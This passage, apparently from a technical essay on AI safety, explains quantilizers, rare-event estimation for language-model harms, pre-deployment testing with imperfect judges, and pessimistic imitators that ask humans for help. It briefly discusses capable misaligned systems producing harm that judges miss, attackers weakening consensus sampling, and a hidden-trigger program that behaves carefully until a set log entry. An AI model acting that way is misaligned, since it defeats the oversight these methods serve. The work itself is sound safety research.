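Quantilization is meant for designers who can't write down the harm that their score leaves out. One could object that if the company can recognise harm well enough to count it, the company should put that harm in the score.

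One answer is that testing allows much more time than selection does. The agent may have only seconds to rank its candidates, but in a test, a group of administrators can spend an hour on one plan, run it on a copy of the server and argue about the result. They only need to recognise harm when they see it, without having a general definition of it.

At an hour per plan and 2,000 working hours a year, reviewing three million plans takes 1,500 person-years, compared with 15 for reviewing 30,000 outputs.

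An automatic judge, such as another language model, could do much of this work. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proves that a developer can certify a low failure rate with an imperfect judge, even when the developer has only estimated the judge's error rates. A more accurate judge reduces the number of samples needed. But if the failure rate is one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless plans would raise about 30,000 false alarms in three million samples, and experts would have to check them all to find perhaps three real failures.

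Missed harms are harder to deal with. If the judge catches half of all harmful plans, a clean result requires twice as many samples. If it never recognises some kind of harm, no number of samples will reveal that harm unless experts also check plans that the judge has passed. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every true failure to have some chance of an expert check. For a harm that the judge always misses, experts would still have to check about three million randomly chosen plans to get a limit of one in a million.

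Li and colleagues also address two ways real testing departs from the rule of three. Developers check results as they arrive and stop when satisfied, whereas the rule assumes they fixed n in advance. Developers also repair the failures they find. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a *new* kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often developers check it. The calculation is like tracking a gambler's bet that new kinds of failure have become rare. Each session without one adds to the gambler's money, and a large enough fortune is strong evidence that they are rare.

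An experiment applied the method to about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the next session had less than a 10% chance of a new kind of failure took 3,045 sessions on average. Combining a cheap judge with occasional reference labels cut the number of reference labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The reference labels came from language models, so the experiment didn't test whether experts can recognise unfamiliar harm. A 10% limit is also much too weak for an imitator, because dividing it by q = 0.01 gives 10, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit a probability.

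The company can correct harms it finds in the imitator and still use the cost bound. For example, if it finds that the imitator sometimes deletes the only backup, it can block every such plan before ranking. If the blocked plans had a total probability of p, each remaining plan becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely, which is a negligible increase when p is small.

### Where expert review fails

Some harms appear only after the test is over. Deleting the only backup does no visible damage until a disk fails, perhaps a year later. Reviewers could check whether a working copy remains, but only if they already know this matters. The human safety record is better evidence about such harms, because human administrators have been freeing up space for years and late harms have had time to appear.

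Reviewers can also miss a harm in the output they examine, such as a security flaw in a long script. If they miss nine in ten flaws of this kind, the true rate can be ten times the limit they calculate. Extra samples don't help if every reviewer misses the same kinds of flaw. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that judges fail to detect.

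The calculation also depends on a ceiling for the cost of one plan. If no plan costs more than C, a clean test of n plans limits the quantilizer's expected cost to about

3C/(nq).

If the worst plan could do 1,000 times as much harm as losing the backup, the same guarantee requires three billion clean samples instead of three million. If the possible harm has no upper limit, no finite number of clean samples can provide that guarantee.

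Finally, the situations in the test may differ from those in use. If every situation is at most B times as common in use as in the test, the imitator's expected cost in use is at most B times its expected cost in the test. Li and colleagues' method can correct for such differences when the developer knows the ratios. But suppose the copy in question is the only backup in 1 of every 1,000 test situations and in 1 of every 50 situations at a new customer. B is then at least 20, and the company may not know this. An agent that selects at every step can also bring about situations that the imitator would rarely reach by itself.

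Even small changes in wording can affect the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup>.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in six of nine categories, this method predicted rates of disallowed content better than deliberately difficult prompts did. Overall, however, it did no better than assuming that rates would stay unchanged. These behaviours were common enough to count, and rarer ones would be harder to predict.

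### Estimating events too rare to sample

Several methods estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them to show up in ordinary sampling. *Importance sampling* draws from an altered model D, in which the event is more common, and gives each output a weight of M(a)/D(a) to correct for the change. Suppose the imitator M deletes the backup in one plan in 10,000, and D does so in one plan in ten. Each deletion then has a weight of 10<sup>-4</sup>/0.1 = 0.001. A thousand draws from D contain about 100 deletions, with a total weight of about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>. A thousand draws from M would most likely contain no deletions.

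Angell and colleagues altered models by adding a vector to their internal activations to push them towards harmful answers. With 1,000 draws per request, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once with its most probable text, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it produced 10,000 random answers per request.

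The method requires access to the model's weights and examples of the harm. If the imitator is altered to make it more likely to delete backups, a harm nobody thought of may stay as rare as before, and the estimate will probably miss it. The comparison with 10,000 samples also can't confirm estimates near one in a million.

Earlier work estimated the probabilities of much rarer events in a simpler setting. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best. A second method recorded the network's final activations, split each into two parts, and recombined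 the parts to get billions of artificial examples. This method does not need to find an input that causes the rare output, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu used the same test and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. For a quantilizer, a false zero is the worst possible error because it makes every value of q look safe. The recombination method tended to overestimate instead, which makes the guarantee weaker but still true. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more. They tested only models with one to four layers, and say that their estimates are not certified limits. *Estimating the expected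 output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling, but Parulekar and Liu note that its results apply to networks with random weights, not trained language models.

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of likelier steps. If one plan in ten crosses the first level of severity, one in ten of those crosses the second, and so on for six levels, the final event has a one-in-a-million probability. A few hundred samples at each level can be enough. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the tests used artificially generated prompts, and the paper warns that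 the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The steps also require a measure that changes gradually as a plan approaches the harm. The number of backup copies left might work for the file server, but no such measure is available for a plan that looks normal until one wrong command. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own method, which repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and favours versions with more extreme scores. The method found hard-to-read passages from a model trained on children's stories. Some consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which no person would write, yet the model gave them a high probability. A designer could use such a search to find examples of excess tail probability without a human distribution for comparison.

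Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tested requests to a much larger number of untested ones. They calculate the probability that each request produces a given harmful output, take the ten highest, and fit a line to

−ln(−ln p)

against the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst file-server situation in 100 has a harm probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>-4</sup>. On such a line the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10<sup>-2</sup> for the worst in 10,000 and 10<sup>-1</sup> for the worst in 100,000. Situations at least as bad as that last one would add at least one in a million to the imitator's average rate. That is the whole allowance at q = 0.01, and a test of 1,000 situations would probably include none of them.

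Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any single request among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across as many as 500,000 requests. When they used 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average (1.3 orders of magnitude). An error of that size in E<sub>M</sub>[c] would change the quantilizer's bound by the same factor.

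Most of these forecasts were for the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which the researchers had to choose in advance. The researchers also assumed that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to billions of requests, but they didn't check it at that scale because calculating the true probabilities would have taken too much computation.

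## Imitators that leave out doubtful actions

A designer who can't test the imitator on millions of plans could instead try to build one that never gives an action more probability than people do. If M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action a, the human safety record again limits the quantilizer's expected harm, including kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

An imitator that always assigns all of its probability can meet this condition only by being perfect. M and H would both sum to one, so if M were below H for some action, it would have to be above H for another. An imperfect imitator therefore has to leave some probability unassigned, and the agent needs something to do with the remainder. The simplest repairs remove doubtful actions and scale up the rest, which leaves no remainder.

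### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Language model developers have long used *truncated sampling*, which removes unlikely tokens at each step. The *top-p* rule keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95. A simpler rule, *ε-sampling*, keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold ε.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why truncation improves text by treating a model as a mixture of the human distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution that keeps its log loss finite. If smoothing makes up at most 20% of the mixture and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a token that no person would write next gets a probability of at most about 4 in a million, so any token with a probability well above that must be one that some person would write next.

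*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* proposes *η-sampling*, which excludes tokens below a probability threshold and lowers that threshold where many continuations are plausible. With ε = 0.0009, the threshold is about 3 in 100,000 when the next token is as uncertain as a fair draw from 1,000 tokens. Judges compared the endings of long documents written by GPT-2 large and preferred η-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%, but they preferred human text to both.

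Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove a guarantee that doesn't need uniform smoothing. Suppose the model gives every token at least 99% of its human probability. Tokens that people would never write then get at most 1% of the probability in total, so a threshold of 1% removes all of them. By the same argument, a threshold of 0.09% works only if every token gets at least 99.91% of its human probability. Real models probably don't meet that condition, since LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimate the probability of rare sentences most.

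Finlayson and colleagues also propose a rule without a threshold. A model's final layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so many different human distributions would lead a well-trained model to the same output. The rule keeps a token only if it has a nonzero probability in all of those distributions. It can therefore reject a likely token and keep a less likely one. It corrects only the errors that the narrow layer causes, not errors from missing data.

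Even a perfect rule of this kind would guarantee only that people sometimes use each remaining token, while the cost bound needs M ≤ H for whole actions. A harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary tokens. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.912 each make a plan with a probability of about 10<sup>-4</sup>, and none of the usual rules would remove any of them. Scaling up the probabilities of the remaining tokens can also make a harmful plan more likely. With p = 0.95, each token can become up to 1/0.95 times as likely, so a plan of 100 tokens can become up to about 170 times as likely.

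Truncation also fails to correct an imitator that stops in only 90% of the cases where it is about to delete the only backup. If the imitator gives "continue" a 10% probability in each such case, only a threshold above 10% would remove that action. If it instead misses the warning signs completely in one case in ten, it gives "continue" a probability of almost 100% in those cases, and no threshold helps.

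The rules can also remove precautions. Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p allowed only "Trump" after "Donald", because GPT-2 gave that word a probability of 0.96. Suppose administrators list the remaining copies before 3% of deletions and delete immediately in the other 97%. Under top-p with p = 0.95, an imitator that has learned this perfectly will never list the copies.

### Rejecting plans that don't look human

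Another repair trains a discriminator to tell human actions from the imitator's. Given equal numbers of each, the ideal discriminator would rate the chance that an action is human at

D(a) = H(a)/(H(a) + M(a)).

The designer could use the discriminator's output D(a) to calculate the ratio H(a)/M(a) as D(a)/(1 − D(a)), then accept each sampled action with that probability, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. The probability of sampling and accepting an action would then be min(M(a), H(a)), which satisfies the condition exactly. In the running example, the discriminator would assign 1/101 to deleting the only backup, and the agent would accept one in 100 sampled deletions, reducing the deletion rate from 10<sup>-4</sup> to the administrators' 10<sup>-6</sup>.

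A real discriminator has to learn from the company's 5,000 human records, which are far too few to estimate how often administrators delete the only backup. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 records with no deletions just to show that administrators do it less often than the imitator does.

The discriminator could reject any action not in the records, but it would then also reject the 3% of administrators' decisions that are new. If an imitator deleted an "old" backup without checking it, the discriminator would still accept the deletion, because administrators delete old backups every day.

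Examples of failure make the task much easier. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, trained a safety model for a robot arm on about 500 simulated runs per task, about 40% of them failures. The model scores each movement before the robot makes it and adjusts those that seem likely to lead to failure. In real trials with displaced objects, the success rate rose from 20–25% to 100%. The model becomes unreliable when objects are more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from their usual positions. Training it also requires failures that are common enough to collect and recognisable enough to label.

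### Comparing several imitators

Another common repair is to train several imitators of the same people, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) train each member on a random resample of the demonstrations. They then train another imitator to copy the expert and avoid situations where the members' predictions differ.

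In the simplest example, the demonstrations never include one of three situations, so the ensemble members' predictions for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the imitator learns to avoid it. The imitator's extra loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, whereas plain cloning's can grow quadratically. The proof assumes that the imitator can represent the expert's policy, and the bound is useful only if the members disagree enough in unfamiliar situations.

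Models in an ensemble may not disagree more about unsafe actions than safe ones. Ahmed and Begum tested an ensemble of five robot policies with different random seeds on 480 recorded episodes. The policies disagreed more on an unsafe step than on a safe one only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, because they tended to agree on the wrong movement. Five networks trained on the same administrators' records could likewise all fail to learn a precaution that appears in only five of those records.

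The members of an ensemble also tend to disagree about rare good actions. An action that appears once in 5,000 records is missing from about 37% of random resamples. With five members, about 90% of such actions will be missing from at least one member's resample, so disagreement will often count against an action an administrator actually took.

Instead of measuring disagreement, an agent can use the lowest probability that any member gives to an action. This minimum is at most H(a) if even one member doesn't overrate a, and it can be a different member for each action. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, develop a version of this idea for k models, of which the designer trusts s without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

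(average of the s lowest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

The sampler gives no answer if it rejects R outputs in a row. With s = 1 and R = 1, it produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. In general, its chance of producing a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. If giving no answer does no harm and the agent doesn't scale up the remaining probability, a quantilizer using these outputs as its base would have an expected cost of at most R/q times those models' average cost. These bounds are relative to the safest imitators, not to people, so they don't help if every imitator deletes the only backup too often.

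The algorithm answers only when the trusted models overlap. If two of three models are safe and share 20% of their probability, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9<sup>R</sup>. Getting that chance below 10% takes R = 22, which also makes the bound on harm 22 times weaker than at R = 1. Long texts are much harder, because even harmless language models may share only an exponentially small part of their probability. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures, and the algorithm never returned a picture from that source. It gave no answer 37% of the time at R = 1 and always answered at R = 4.

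The idea comes from work on copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half and combines the models, so that a text found in only one half can't have much influence. The same method would limit the effect of one saboteur's plan, but not of similar plans that appear in both halves. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) warns that the original way of combining the models may be hard to compute for text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) adds that the guarantee holds for a single prompt but not across many, which matters for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

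### The pessimistic imitator

An ensemble contains only a few models of how people behave, and the right one may not be among them. The *pessimistic imitator* in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead uses every model of the person that is still credible. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

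1. The imitator holds a collection of possible models of the *demonstrator*, the person it imitates. Each model π starts with a prior weight w(π). The imitator multiplies this weight by the probability that π gave to each action the demonstrator chose, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. It ignores its own actions, which aren't evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those above it. The models it keeps form the *top set*.
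3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it: M(a) = min π(a).
4. These probabilities leave a remainder, θ = 1 − Σ M(a). With probability θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose an administrator has to delete or keep a copy of a backup, and the imitator has three models of that administrator.

| Model | Current weight | Deletes | Keeps | In the top set at α = 0.05? | In the top set at α = 0.005? |
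|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 95% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.09 | 80% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10% | 90% | No | Yes |

At α = 0.05, Model 2 stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, and Model 3 drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either remaining model gives it, so it deletes the copy 80% of the time and keeps it 5% of the time. It asks for help the other 15% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average all three models and delete the copy 92.8% of the time.

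If Model 2 is correct, the pessimistic imitator deletes the copy by itself 80% of the time, as often as the administrator would, and keeps it less often than the administrator would. The administrator also deletes the copy in 80% of the cases where the imitator asks, which adds 12 percentage points. The combined rate is 92%, or 1.15 times the administrator's own. In general, the combined rate for an action a is at most (1 + θ)H(a), as long as the top set contains the true model.

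If Model 3 is correct, the imitator at α = 0.05 deletes the copy by itself eight times as often as the administrator would. Lowering α to 0.005 brings Model 3 into the top set. The imitator then deletes the copy 10% of the time, keeps it 5% of the time and asks for help the other 85% of the time.

This design also handles the altered programs that defeat ordinary Bayesian imitation, such as "careful until log entry 2<sup>20</sup>, then maximises free space". When the log reaches that entry, the program's predictions differ from those of the careful models. If the program still has enough weight, this difference makes the imitator ask for help; otherwise, the imitator ignores the program. In both cases, the program's strange plan gets no more probability than the true model gives it.

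### How often it asks for help

Several theorems in the paper describe how the imitator behaves over time, assuming that one of its models, π<sub>d</sub>, is exactly right. Theorem 2 states that this model always stays in the top set with probability at least

1 − α/w(π<sub>d</sub>).

If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million, α = 10<sup>-8</sup> gives a probability of at least 99%.

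Theorem 1 limits the requests for help. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = Aα<sup>-3</sup>(24/w(π<sub>d</sub>) + 12).

Because the sum of the cubes of θ is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, though the requests may never stop. For example, θ could equal 1/√t at step t. The cubes would then add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. By Theorem 3, the imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's at a similar rate.

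In the paper's toy test, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop fitting their wishes.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10<sup>-14</sup>, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation in three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. After 1,000 steps of one run, the credible models assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to a particular recommendation for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%.

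The theorem's guarantee is far more conservative than this result. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> for this test, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about the first 32,768 steps. The test is easy in one respect, because the correct model is in the collection by construction.

### The bound for a quantilizer

Suppose a quantilizer uses the pessimistic imitator as its base, and the true model is in the top set. With probability θ, the agent asks a person to act. Otherwise it scales up the remaining probabilities by 1/(1 − θ) so that they add up to one, and selects from their top fraction q. Its probability of taking action a by itself is then

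S(a) ≤ (1 − θ) × M(a)/((1 − θ)q) = M(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q.

The harm from the agent's own actions is therefore at most E<sub>H</sub>[c]/q, the original human bound. The person's actions add only θE<sub>H</sub>[c]. With q = 0.01 and θ = 0.15, this raises the total bound from 100 to 100.15 times E<sub>H</sub>[c]. In the running example, the agent deletes the only backup at most once in 10,000 decisions, instead of once in 100 with the flawed imitator.

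If nobody is available to help, the agent has to act every time. The factor (1 − θ) at the start of the formula then disappears, and the bound becomes

E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ E<sub>H</sub>[c]/(q(1 − θ)).

With θ = 0.15, the factor is about 118, and with θ = 0.99 it is 10,000. Scaling up the remainder has the same effect on the bound as choosing a smaller q. A designer can compensate by selecting from a larger fraction, q/(1 − θ), but only up to θ = 1 − q. Beyond that, even sampling from all of the imitator's plans would give a looser bound than the original.

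Restoring the bound makes the quantilizer less useful. Suppose the administrators take a clever but unusual action once in 5,000 decisions, and credible models give it a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. The imitator uses the lowest figure, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the action on its own at most once in 1,000 decisions. With the administrators themselves as its base, it could take the action as often as once in 50.

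### Many steps

When the imitator acts step by step without any selection, each step can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to 1 + θ. If harms add up and no step affects later situations, this at most doubles the expected harm. But some harms need a particular combination of steps, and for those the factors multiply. Their product is at most e raised to the sum of the θ values, which is the expected number of requests for help. The 487 requests in the toy test would therefore allow a factor of up to e<sup>487</sup>.

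Another difficulty is that the limit on requests holds only on average. A harmful event could tend to occur in exactly those unusual runs where the imitator asks much more than expected. If the imitator causes the event with probability p, the expected sum of θ³ in those runs can be as high as s/p. The sum of θ over t steps can then be as high as t<sup>2/3</sup>(s/p)<sup>1/3</sup>. Writing P<sub>H</sub> for the probability of the event if the demonstrator had acted throughout, the argument gives

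p × exp(−t<sup>2/3</sup>(s/p)<sup>1/3</sup>) ≤ P<sub>H</sub>.

Solving for p gives a limit of roughly t²s/(ln(1/P<sub>H</sub>))³, which is essentially Theorem 5. The limit is *polylogarithmic*, meaning it shrinks only as a power of the logarithm. If the demonstrator's risk falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit on the imitator's risk falls only about eightfold. With the toy test's settings, the limit drops below 1 only when P<sub>H</sub> is less than about e raised to −6 × 10<sup>19</sup>. But if the demonstrator would never cause an event, p must also be zero.

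The theorem also assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way no matter who chooses it. A company that watches its administrators more closely than its agent would violate that assumption.

Selecting once among complete plans avoids these growing factors. If the imitator writes a plan without help, the plan's probability is a product of minimums, each no higher than the human probability. M ≤ H therefore holds for the whole plan, and the quantilizer's factor is 1/q however long the plan is.

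The total unassigned probability grows with the length of the plan. If the credible models leave 1% unassigned at each token, the imitator finishes a 1,000-token plan without asking for help only about 4 times in 100,000. If the agent always had to act, the factor in the quantilizer's bound at q = 0.01 would be about 2.3 million. Much of the disagreement between models could be about harmless choices of wording, but taking the minimum across models counts all disagreement the same way.

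### Limiting KL divergence instead

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes the pessimistic imitator as a base for agents with a KL limit. Its Theorem 4 states that any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator, as long as the true model is in the top set. The proof takes one line. KL(S‖M) averages the logarithm of S(a)/M(a), and replacing M(a) with the larger H(a) can only make each term smaller, so

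KL(S‖H) ≤ KL(S‖M) ≤ b.

An agent could have a small divergence from an ordinary imitator but an infinite divergence from the people being imitated. An imitator that leaves out doubtful actions assigns probability M(a) = 0 to any action a that the demonstrator would never take, so any agent with a finite divergence from this imitator must avoid that action too.

Even with this base, a KL limit restrains people's rarest actions much less tightly than a quantilizer does.

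The limit may also rule out every agent that always acts. Because the imitator's probabilities add up to only 1 − θ, any agent that always acts has a divergence of at least ln(1/(1 − θ)). For the 1,000-token plan above, that is about 10 nats. The paper therefore lets the agent decline to act, and suggests giving unfinished sequences a score of zero so that the agent acts whenever the limit allows. Ideally, the agent would ask a person for help instead of stopping.

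### What the guarantee requires

The strongest assumption is that the collection contains an exact model of the demonstrator. If no model in it captures how the administrators recognize the only backup, the minimum won't either. The imitator may then be confident and wrong, like an ensemble whose members share a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* acknowledges that the assumption is often unrealistic and suggests, without proving it, that a close approximation might be enough.

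A designer could use a very large collection of models, such as all programs that run within a time limit, but the true model's starting weight would then be tiny. If a program describing the administrators takes 1,000 bits, that weight is about 2<sup>−1000</sup>, and keeping the true model in the top set with 99% probability requires an α of about 10<sup>−303</sup>. The top set would then contain an enormous number of models, and the theorem's limit on requests would be astronomically large.

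Nobody knows the true model's weight, so the designer must guess α. A value that is too high may exclude the true model, and one that is too low leads to needless requests. Starting with a long run of human decisions can raise the true model's weight if many of the wrong models make different predictions during that run. It doesn't help against models that differ from the true one only in situations that haven't come up yet.

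The remaining obstacle is computation, because nobody can update weights for every plausible model of a person and find the lowest probability that any of them gives an action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports no experiment with a pessimistic base because its authors knew of no practical approximation. They thought an ensemble might be a start, but were reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The agreement among Ahmed and Begum's five robot policies shows why that caution is reasonable.

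Consensus sampling runs on existing models and uses a similar minimum, so it is probably the closest practical substitute. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken consensus sampling. The paper proposes recording how often the algorithm accepts outputs and excluding models that prove unsafe for a particular task. Neither method is designed to cover every credible model of a person.

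*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) keeps the requests for help but drops the Bayesian calculation. It assumes that a mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, the paper proves that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

If the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the standard sense, the rate of requests and the total extra chance of catastrophe both approach zero as the run gets longer. This is a far stronger lifetime guarantee than a polylogarithmic one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change what happens next, with requests and lost reward both growing more slowly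 than the number of steps.

The similarity assumption would fail on the file server if two situations looked almost the same but only one had a spare backup. The 2024 algorithm also assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation. This assumption suits an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, but it would leave a quantilizer with only one action to choose from in each situation.
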